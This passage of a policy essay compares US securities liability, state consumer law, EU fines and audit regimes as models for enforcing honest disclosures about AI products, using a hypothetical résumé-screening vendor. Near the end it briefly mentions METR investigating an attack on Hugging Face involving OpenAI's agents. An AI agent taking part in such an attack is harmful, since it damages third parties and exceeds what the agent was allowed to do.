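A vendor could also run many small tests and report only the best one. Suppose the true shortlisting rate for applicants with gaps is 30% and the vendor runs ten tests on 50 such applicants each. The chance that at least one test shows 40% or more is nearly 60%. The vendor could then truthfully report a result that doesn't show the problem. Requiring it to report every test, or to register each one with the regulator beforehand, would prevent this.

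Vendors can also obscure a low shortlisting rate by defining a group too broadly. If the vendor counted anyone with a month between jobs as having a career gap, it might add 2,000 people whom the tool shortlists at the normal rate of 42.5%. The group's rate would then be 1,150 out of 3,000, or 38%. The regulator should therefore define the groups. It would also have to watch for vendors that narrow their documented uses until an awkward disclosure item no longer applies.

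Some vendors may disclose so much that the important figure is hard to find. A table of results for 400 overlapping groups would satisfy the rule but hide that figure, much as the 20 numbers did in Jin et al.'s game. Requiring vendors to list the largest shortfalls first would help.

The middle answer could also become standard across the industry. If every vendor of hiring tools withholds the same result, an employer cannot get it by buying elsewhere. Since the regulator would hold the withheld figures, it could publish their average and range without naming any vendor. It could also stop accepting the middle answer for items that most vendors withhold without a good reason.

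## Attaching liability to false and missing statements

If the law requires the résumé vendor to report its shortlisting rate for applicants with career gaps, the vendor can hide a bad result only by entering a false figure or leaving the field empty. The liability rules determine what it risks by doing either. American securities law has worked out such rules in unusual detail, and it treats a false fact, a mistaken opinion, a failed forecast and plain silence differently.

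### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Companies face the strictest liability for the registration statement they file before selling shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act, *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets buyers sue if the statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Hunton, a law firm, notes in *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* that buyers need not prove that the company intended to defraud them or that they relied on the statement.

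The company is liable even if it acted honestly. It can avoid paying a buyer by proving that the buyer already knew the truth, and it can reduce the damages by proving that the shares fell for some other reason. If an investor paid $50 for a share that is worth $30 when the case begins, the company owes up to $20. Buyers can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, but these defendants are not liable if they prove they investigated with reasonable care. This gives people outside the management a strong reason to check the document.

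Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the 1934 Act, covers false or misleading statements made in connection with trading in shares, wherever they appear, including in annual reports and interviews. These cases are much harder to win because investors must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Their complaint must also allege specific facts pointing to scienter, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. Those facts must support an inference of scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

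Recklessness can include a refusal to find out. A standard quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026) treats people as deliberately reckless if they had reasonable grounds to believe that they had misstated or omitted material facts, and could have obtained those facts "without extraordinary effort" but did not. Suppose the résumé vendor's engineers suspect a problem with career gaps and could check for it in an afternoon. If the vendor tells employers that the tool is fair without checking, it would probably be reckless by this standard. Colorado's duty to disclose known limitations contains no such rule.

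### Silence, opinions and forecasts

A company does not violate Rule 10b-5 by silence alone, even about something the law required it to disclose. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that SEC rules required companies to disclose known trends like this one.

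In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because it leaves out something important, but not over a pure omission. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake commits a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert tells a half-truth. The Court contrasted the rule with Section 11 of the Securities Act, which expressly covers required facts that a company leaves out, and noted that the SEC can still punish companies that break its disclosure rules.

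If AI law copied Rule 10b-5, a vendor that published nothing would be safer from liability than one that advertised a 40% shortlisting rate without mentioning career gaps. The Section 11 wording suits a documentation mandate better, because leaving a required field empty would itself be a violation.

Opinions are harder to judge than statements of fact. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it omitted facts about the opinion's basis that conflict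 with what a reasonable investor would assume.

For example, an employer that reads "We believe the tool treats applicants fairly" would assume that the vendor had tested this. If the vendor had run no test, or its test had shown a 12.5-point shortfall, the sentence would be misleading even if the vendor's managers sincerely believed it.

Forecasts have had their own safe harbour since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In private lawsuits, the safe harbour protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong, or if investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Many courts therefore protect a company that gave good warnings even if its managers did not believe the forecast. Boilerplate warnings are not supposed to qualify, but courts have often been lenient towards them.

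The safe harbour does not cover financial statements or a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic could not use it for its prospectus. An AI version should likewise exclude test results, which describe the past. It could protect a vendor's estimate of how its tool will perform on an employer's applicants, if the vendor explained how those applicants might differ from the ones it tested the tool on.

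### Warnings about things that had already happened

A safe harbour for forecasts does not settle whether a company's risk factors may warn that something could happen when it already has. In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), Judge Ikuta of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recounted the allegations of investors suing Google's parent company. They alleged that Google discovered in the spring of 2018 that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside software developers for three years. They also alleged that Google kept access records for only two weeks, so it could only estimate that the fault had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

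An internal memo warned that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet repeated its general warnings about security and stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault in October, Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days. The court let the claims over the two quarterly reports proceed but dismissed those over ten other statements.

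Alphabet later agreed to pay investors $350 million without admitting liability, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2024). A separate consumer class action over the same core facts recovered $7.5 million, according to *Alphabet*, a page by the investors' law firm, Robbins Geller. That is about 2% of the investors' settlement. Financial losses are easier to prove than harm from exposed data, but a drafter who wants to protect job applicants or patients should not expect investors' lawsuits to compensate them.

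In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outside developers might misuse people's data. Investors allege that it already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that investors had adequately alleged that the warnings were misleading, because they presented a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on it.

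In February 2026 the district court allowed part of the claim over the risk factors to proceed. Facebook had argued that it made no sense to deceive the public through warnings buried in a long filing written by lawyers. The judge replied that companies make these filings to inform the market. That answer is useful because an AI developer with a 200-page system card might try a similar defence. But the ruling came nine years after Facebook filed the report, and investors still had to prove their case.

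The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2025), which sided with Facebook, objects that risk factors are about the future and that reasonable investors do not read them as statements about the past. Kocinski (2025), in *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures*, calls the Ninth Circuit's approach an outlier and says the appeals courts remain split. WLF's objection is weaker for AI documentation, because an employer reads a list of limitations to learn what the tool does now, and saying that a failure "may" happen implies that the vendor has not seen it happen.

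Lawyers have found a way to limit the effect of these rulings. In *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider stating that investors should not assume a listed risk has yet to materialise. Any company can add that sentence to any filing, so readers cannot learn from it which risks have occurred. The firm also suggests saying when a risk has materialised, which is much more helpful. An AI rule should require developers to disclose which risks have materialised and give the general disclaimer no legal effect.

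### Whether liability improves disclosure

The broadest evidence comes from comparing countries. For *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer surveyed lawyers in 49 countries about the rules for selling shares to the public. They scored how much each country required companies to disclose, how easily investors could recover losses caused by misleading documents, and what powers the regulator had. Countries with stronger disclosure rules and easier private lawsuits had more developed stock markets, while the regulator's powers seemed to matter little.

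In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009), Howell Jackson and Mark Roe challenged the last finding by measuring regulators' budgets and staff instead of their formal powers. By that measure, public enforcement was about as important as disclosure rules and more important than private liability. Both studies compare countries that differ in many other ways, and a large stock market can lead to better laws as well as result from them. The disagreement is still relevant to Colorado, which gave its attorney general strong formal powers but funding for less than half a staff position.

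Two studies of changes within the United States suggest that the threat of lawsuits discourages disclosure. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 class actions over disclosure and found that the companies disclosed less after investors sued them. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang, 2018) examined state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on a company's behalf. After these laws passed, companies in those states published more earnings forecasts and wrote longer explanations of their results.

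Joel Houston and colleagues found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019). When court rulings reduced the risk of class actions, the affected companies published fewer forecasts than others, and when the risk rose they published more. In *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), James Naughton and colleagues found that foreign companies also disclosed less after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling protected them from many American lawsuits.

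Different kinds of lawsuit may explain some of the conflict. A company that fears being sued for hiding bad news has a reason to publish it early, while one that was just sued over its own statements has a reason to say less. Most of these studies also count forecasts, which have no close equivalent in a model card. Nelson and Pritchard's study is a better guide. It found that, before companies were required to disclose risk factors, those at greater risk of being sued gave fuller and clearer warnings.

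Liability can also encourage companies to use vague words instead of exact ones. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, had described its cars both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a published engineering definition. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) report that a federal court let investors sue over "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless", which it took to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The three lawyers conclude that companies are safer using plain, nontechnical language in public statements that nobody can measure against a definition.

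That is sensible advice for a client, but following it would leave deployers worse informed. If the law punishes only false statements, it pushes vendors towards vague ones, which are hard to prove false.

The Cruise case also shows how mandatory disclosure can make a company's other statements more accurate. After one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The court compared that claim with what Cruise had to tell regulators and found the difference large enough for the investors' lawsuit to proceed. An employer could compare a vendor's advertisements with its required documentation in the same way.

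### Colorado's right to cure

Colorado treats a breach of its documentation duty as a deceptive trade practice. If the attorney general thinks a developer can still correct the breach, the state must first send a notice, and the developer then has 60 days to fix it. This right to cure excludes developers that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires on 1 January 2030.

Consider what this does to the résumé vendor's incentives. Suppose that vague wording earns the vendor $500,000 from employers who would otherwise have bought another tool, and that the attorney general has a 10% chance of catching it. A vendor that cares only about money will stop if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

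0.10 × penalty > $500,000, so the penalty must exceed $5 million.

Under a right to cure, a vendor pays no penalty for a first breach if it corrects the breach after notice. It can write "results may vary" instead of the real figure, keep the extra revenue, and send customers the figure only if it receives a notice. An exception for knowing breaches helps only when the state can prove what the vendor knew. If it can do so in half the cases it detects, the chance of a penalty falls from 10% to 5%.

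| Rule | Chance that the vendor pays | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| No right to cure | 10% | More than $5 million |
| Right to cure except for knowing breaches, which the state can prove half the time | 5% | More than $10 million |
| Right to cure every first breach | 0% | No penalty is large enough |
| No right to cure, and audits raise detection to 50% | 50% | More than $1 million |

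Colorado's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and each consumer or transaction can count as a separate violation. If a court counted each vague document sent to an employer as one violation, the vendor would need more than 250 customers in the state for the maximum penalty to exceed $5 million. If the court instead counted each applicant who lost a place on a shortlist, at about 50 a year per employer, the maximum would pass $5 million in a year with only six employers.

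A small vendor with annual sales of $400,000 cannot pay a $5 million penalty, so raising the penalty above what it owns will not deter it any further. Detecting more violations works better, because it reduces the penalty needed to deter them.

The exception for knowing breaches could be very broad. Colorado requires developers to disclose only limitations they know about, so a vendor that breaches the rule by leaving one out must have known of it. If that knowledge makes the breach knowing, the attorney general would never have to offer a cure for a missing limitation. The vendor could reply that it knew about the limitation but honestly thought "may vary" described it adequately. The statute does not specify whether "knowingly" refers to the limitation or to the breach, and the attorney general could clarify this by rule.

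A right to cure is still reasonable for honest mistakes. A small vendor that misunderstands a new form should get a chance to correct it, and a corrected document helps employers sooner than a lawsuit would. However, the correction does not help applicants whom the tool has already passed over.

Each year from January 2028, the attorney general must report how many actions the office filed, how many cure periods it offered, and how many developers and deployers failed to use them. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure and expires with it. Legislators can therefore expect only two reports, in 2028 and 2029, before they see how the law works without a compulsory warning.

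### Fault for a discriminatory shortlist

Colorado's new law gives employers and applicants no right to sue over bad documentation. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the court must then divide fault between the developer and the deployer. If the court in a $2 million case assigned 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the deployer, the developer would owe $1.2 million and the deployer $800,000.

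The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a manner that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". This is fair to a developer whose customer chooses tenants with a tool meant for office jobs, but it also gives developers a reason to describe the permitted uses as narrowly as possible.

For example, the vendor could state that a recruiter must read every résumé before relying on the ranking. At five minutes each, reading 2,000 résumés a year would take about 167 hours, which is the work the employer bought the tool to avoid. If the employer relied on the ranking alone, the vendor could argue that this was not the documented use, and the employer would take the blame for ignoring an instruction the vendor never expected it to follow.

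The statute's wording limits this tactic. Its listed terms are alternatives, so a vendor that documents a narrow use but advertises a broad one can still be liable. An applicant would need the vendor's sales presentations, emails and default settings to prove this. A better rule would make a developer responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses and disregard any condition the developer knows most customers cannot meet. It should still give vendors a reason to write "We have not tested warehouse jobs", because that warning is true and useful to employers.

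Colorado also restricts indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs or damages. A contract between a developer and a deployer cannot protect either from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. In the $2 million case, the vendor could not use its standard terms to make the employer pay the vendor's $1.2 million share. Without this ban, a large vendor could pass the whole cost of a bad tool to small customers and would have less reason to improve it.

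The ban could also stop a vendor with an unusually fair tool from showing its confidence by promising to pay an employer's discrimination claims, a promise much like the warranties in Grossman's model. Colorado would probably void that promise to the extent that it covered the employer's own conduct. Both companies can still buy insurance, and an insurer might demand test results before setting a price.

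Under one exception, a developer can enforce an indemnity against a deployer that uses the system in a way the developer never intended, documented or marketed, but only if the developer complied with the documentation duty. A developer that leaves out known limitations could lose this protection. If it is worried about misuse, that risk may be a stronger incentive to disclose them than a penalty the attorney general will probably never seek.

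### Fines and product liability in the EU

The EU relies more on fines. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities will be able to impose fines up to the same limits on providers of high-risk systems who breach their duties, including the duty to supply proper instructions. For small and medium-sized providers of these systems, the limit is whichever amount is lower.

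A résumé vendor with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €600,000. If it earned €500,000 by giving vague instructions and the authorities had a 10% chance of catching it, the expected fine would be at most €60,000. Even the maximum fine would make vagueness unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeded 83%. The lower maximum protects small companies from ruin, but the authorities must then check their documents often or rely on other sanctions, such as ordering a product off the market.

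A new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Because it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, a patient injured by diagnostic software could use it but a rejected job applicant could not.

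When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable uses. A narrow description of use therefore protects a developer less than it does in Colorado. The directive's introduction adds that a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Developers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

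### False statements under state and federal law

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore be liable for an honest but careless error, which makes the standard stricter than scienter but more lenient than Section 11.

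Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report that the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Pao and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly bans materially false or misleading statements in developers' confidential reports to the state. Neither ban would cover a false shortlisting rate, because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

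General consumer protection law can cover ordinary products. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals AI software that summarised patients' conditions. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and had misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

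Pieces paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any accuracy figure it advertised, or to have an independent auditor confirm the figure. For five years, it also had to give customers documentation of the software's known limitations and potentially harmful uses. Texas thus obtained for Pieces' customers much of what Colorado's law will require, without passing a new law. But the case began with an advertised number, and a competitor that had advertised "very few hallucinations" would have been harder to challenge.

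The FTC has a similar power over deceptive claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text because Workado had built it mainly for academic writing.

### What a deployer can recover

An employer that bought the résumé tool because of a false document could sue for misrepresentation. American courts generally require the employer to show that the vendor made a false statement of fact, that the vendor knew it was false or was careless about whether it was true, that the employer reasonably relied on it, and that the employer lost money as a result. Many courts restrict claims based only on carelessness when the two sides have a contract.

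Having to prove reliance is a serious obstacle. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let investors presume reliance, because share prices in an efficient market reflect public statements whether or not a particular buyer read them. Software has no such market price, so if nobody at the employer opened the document before signing, the employer will struggle to show that a false sentence in it affected the purchase. Modeling the right to sue on Section 11, which generally does not require reliance, could avoid this problem.

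The contract may remove most of the vendor's remaining liability. Software vendors commonly sell their products "as is", disclaim any promise of accuracy and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Their contracts often state that earlier documents are not part of the agreement and that the customer did not rely on them. They also limit damages, typically to the fees for the past year. An employer that paid $30,000 a year and lost $800,000 in a discrimination case might recover only $30,000 from the vendor, even if it won its claim against the vendor.

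A large customer, such as a hospital group, can negotiate to attach the documentation to the contract, have the vendor warrant that the test results are accurate, and raise the limit on damages. Small customers usually have to accept the vendor's terms. Securities law protects small investors from a similar problem by voiding any agreement to give up their rights under it. An AI statute could similarly make the required documentation part of every contract and void any term that disclaims it, while leaving the two sides free to negotiate everything else.

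### Matching liability to the statement

The securities rules suggest that a single standard would work badly. Strict liability for every sentence would discourage vendors from offering estimates, and a requirement to prove intent for every empty field would let most omissions go unpunished. A drafter could instead set the standard according to what the vendor wrote:

| What the developer did | Suggested standard | Closest securities rule |
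|---|---|---|
| Left a required field empty | Liable whatever its intent | Section 11 |
| Reported a wrong test result | Must correct it and compensate deployers; also pays a penalty if it knew or was reckless | Section 11 for compensation, Rule 10b-5 for the penalty |
| Wrote "may" about a failure it had observed | Same as for a false statement | The Alphabet and Facebook rulings |
| Estimated performance on the deployer's own cases | Protected if it gave the basis and specific reasons for doubt, and did not know the estimate was wrong | *Omnicare* and the 1995 safe harbour |

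An exact answer should never expose a vendor to more liability than a vague one. If a vendor reports 30% from an honest test and a later test gives 33%, it should only have to update the figure. If it has the 30% result on file but writes "somewhat fewer", it should pay at least as much as if it had left the field empty.

Exact answers can also help people sue the vendor. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, whose software screens applicants, was legally responsible for discrimination as an agent of the employers that used it. A vendor that publishes a shortfall for people who took time off for illness gives such applicants evidence. To soften this, lawmakers could let courts reduce penalties for a vendor that disclosed the problem promptly and warned its customers how to avoid it. But they should not bar applicants from using the figure,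 because the people the tool passed over have few other ways to learn what happened.

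## Checking that disclosures are true

A penalty for a false shortlisting rate deters the résumé vendor only if someone can discover that the rate is false. The employer usually can't, because it sees neither the vendor's test records nor the applicants in the test. Investors also have difficulty verifying a company's accounts, and securities law gives them several overlapping checks. Most of these checks are weakest on risk factors, the part of a company's disclosures most like an AI product's known limitations.

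### Who checks a securities filing

The oldest check is the audit. An outside accounting firm tests a sample of the records behind the annual accounts, for example by asking a bank to confirm the company's balance, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress added checks in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. Each year, managers must assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. At larger companies, the auditor gives its own opinion on those controls. The Act also created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most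 kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

SEC staff must review every reporting company's filings at least once every three years, but they do not normally inspect the company's records.

Auditors must read a company's risk factors to see whether they contradict the accounts, but they do not audit the risk factors themselves. If a software company wrote there that its product had failed twice when it had failed 20 times, the auditor would have no duty to find out. The executives' certification would cover that statement, but no outsider would test it. A law that copied the securities audit would therefore leave an AI developer's statements about its product's limitations unchecked.

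### What the checks achieved and cost

The best evidence on internal-control reports comes from Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), which compared companies near a size threshold. Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to begin reporting on their controls in 2004, while smaller ones could wait until 2007. The rule made companies more cautious about the profits they reported, as Congress had intended, but it also nearly doubled audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

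The reports also missed many weaknesses in companies' controls. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time.

People other than auditors or the SEC often expose outright fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. These figures leave out any frauds that audits prevented, and most of the cases began before Sarbanes-Oxley. They still suggest that an AI law should protect engineers who report that a developer hid a test.

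An auditor may also be reluctant to upset the company that pays it. The clearest test of this is a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just under the legal limit even when it was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

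### What readers can check in AI documents

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that people outside the leading AI companies cannot reliably check what those companies say about safety and security. Two studies of individual claims illustrate the problem.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, took 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Mahule rated the support for each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the policy work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

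| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The claims that matter most to a cautious deployer were the hardest to verify. A well-supported claim can still be false, because a vendor could score well by inventing a test and describing it in detail. The sample also mixes developers' own statements with HELM's, so the percentages do not describe developers alone.

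Mahule's interval for the 38.1% runs from 33.5% to 42.8%, almost exactly what 412 independent claims would give. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and a developer that supports one claim poorly probably supports others poorly too, so the interval is likely too narrow.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury applied a stricter test to 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers, asking whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. An outsider could do so directly for about 13 claims (21%), though with so few claims the margin of error is at least 10 percentage points. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context of the evaluation. Developers could remove the first two by writing more carefully.

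A disclosure can't be checked if the developer never publishes it. Besides the documentation for downstream providers, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a six-page official template. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. The duty had applied to new models for five months by then, and many major developers had released updated models, but none of those developers had published a summary. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so the count may be a poor guide to compliance since then.

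Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the five summaries with 242 measures of clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension. A regulator could use these measures to find empty or confusing fields quickly, but it would need the developer's records to learn whether the developer had left out a source of data.

### The enforcement gap

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which laws on training-data disclosure fall short. The required facts may not serve the law's purpose, there may be nobody to ensure that companies report them accurately (the "enforcement gap"), and the reports may not change what developers do.

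Advocates often propose the nutrition label as a model for AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of the labels misstated vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless abandoned random testing. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Competitors can sue over false labels, but these suits are an unreliable substitute. Shen and colleagues say that the juice company POM Wonderful successfully sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate blueberry juice. The Supreme Court did rule that POM could sue, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

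California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data, has similar weaknesses. It names no agency to enforce it, sets no standard format and does not mention audits. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure. A developer that lists the copyrighted books it trained on may also be sued for copyright infringement, at a cost far above the penalty for a vague summary.

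Questioning a model also cannot settle what was in its training data, because a model can memorise a passage without ever repeating it to a user and can produce a passage word for word without having trained on it. Shen and colleagues want legislators to make one agency responsible for enforcement and fund it, and not to require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them.

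This problem is less severe for the résumé vendor's main disclosure, because anyone with the tool and suitable résumés can measure how often it shortlists people with career gaps. But only the vendor's records can disprove "We trained the tool on résumés from 40 industries" or "We have not tested warehouse jobs". For each required item, a drafter should ask what evidence would show it to be false and who could get that evidence.

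### Can anybody do the auditing?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2024 Stanford University essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether governments could carry out the most popular proposals for regulating AI. It concludes that no US agency was well placed or funded to audit AI systems. Governments could rely on outside auditors, but would then have to trust the auditors' independence and accuracy, which the essay calls "notoriously difficult".

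Guha and colleagues also point out that experts disagree about how to measure qualities such as fairness, and that some definitions conflict. Suppose 100 applicants without career gaps include 60 qualified people, and 100 with gaps include 40. A tool shortlists half of the qualified people and a tenth of the unqualified in each group:

| | Without gaps | With gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people shortlisted | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
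| Unqualified people shortlisted | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Everyone shortlisted | 34 of 100 (34%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| Qualified share of the shortlist | 30 of 34 (88%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |

One auditor could call this tool fair because qualified people have the same chance in both groups. Another could call it unfair because people with gaps get fewer places, or because an employer has more reason to doubt those who do get one. An auditor asked only to confirm the 50% in the first row would not have to decide which view is right. This objection is therefore much stronger against certifying a product as "fair" than against checking a number.

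### California's approach

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Developers of the most capable models have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues favour this approach because AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and the disclosures can inform later laws.

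SB 53 relies on developers' disclosures more than it provides for checking them. Developers must describe the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and may redact trade secrets from their published safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The Carnegie report itself urges California to strengthen its system of evaluators and to make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

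California began to do the first of these in September 2026 with two laws on who may check AI systems. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and only auditors on it may then carry out a "covered AI audit". *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) describes this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

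The definition is closer to Sarbanes-Oxley's internal-control report than to a product test. An auditor could confirm that a vendor has sound procedures for recording its tests without learning whether the vendor's tool really shortlists 30% of applicants with career gaps. Illinois has a law mandating annual independent audits, but only for major developers of the most advanced models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

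Independent checks on frontier AI developers will be difficult to secure. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. Few non-profits could have paid for such an inquiry themselves. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong.

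Experts also move between the two sides. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the past year. California could set a similar waiting period for AI auditors.

### Four ways to check the résumé vendor

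Suppose the vendor reports that its tool shortlists 40% of qualified applicants with career gaps, when the true figure is 30%. A legislator could rely on any of four arrangements to expose this:

| Arrangement | Cost | Independence | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement by an executive | A few hours of staff time | None | Errors that the executive finds before signing |
| Third-party testing | Thousands of dollars for a narrow product, far more for a general-purpose model | Depends on who chooses and pays the tester | False or outdated results |
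| Regulator's document requests | Staff time at the agency and the vendor | High | Hidden tests and false claims of "not tested" |
| Testing by the deployer | Staff time at every deployer | High | Problems with the deployer's own cases |

A sworn statement is useful mainly because it gives a named person a reason to ask questions. An executive who must certify the 40% may ask the engineers for the test file and discover a mistake. But the signature will not reveal a figure the executive already knows is false. In 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their filings. Investors hardly reacted, according to *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2007), though the executives may still have read their filings more carefully.

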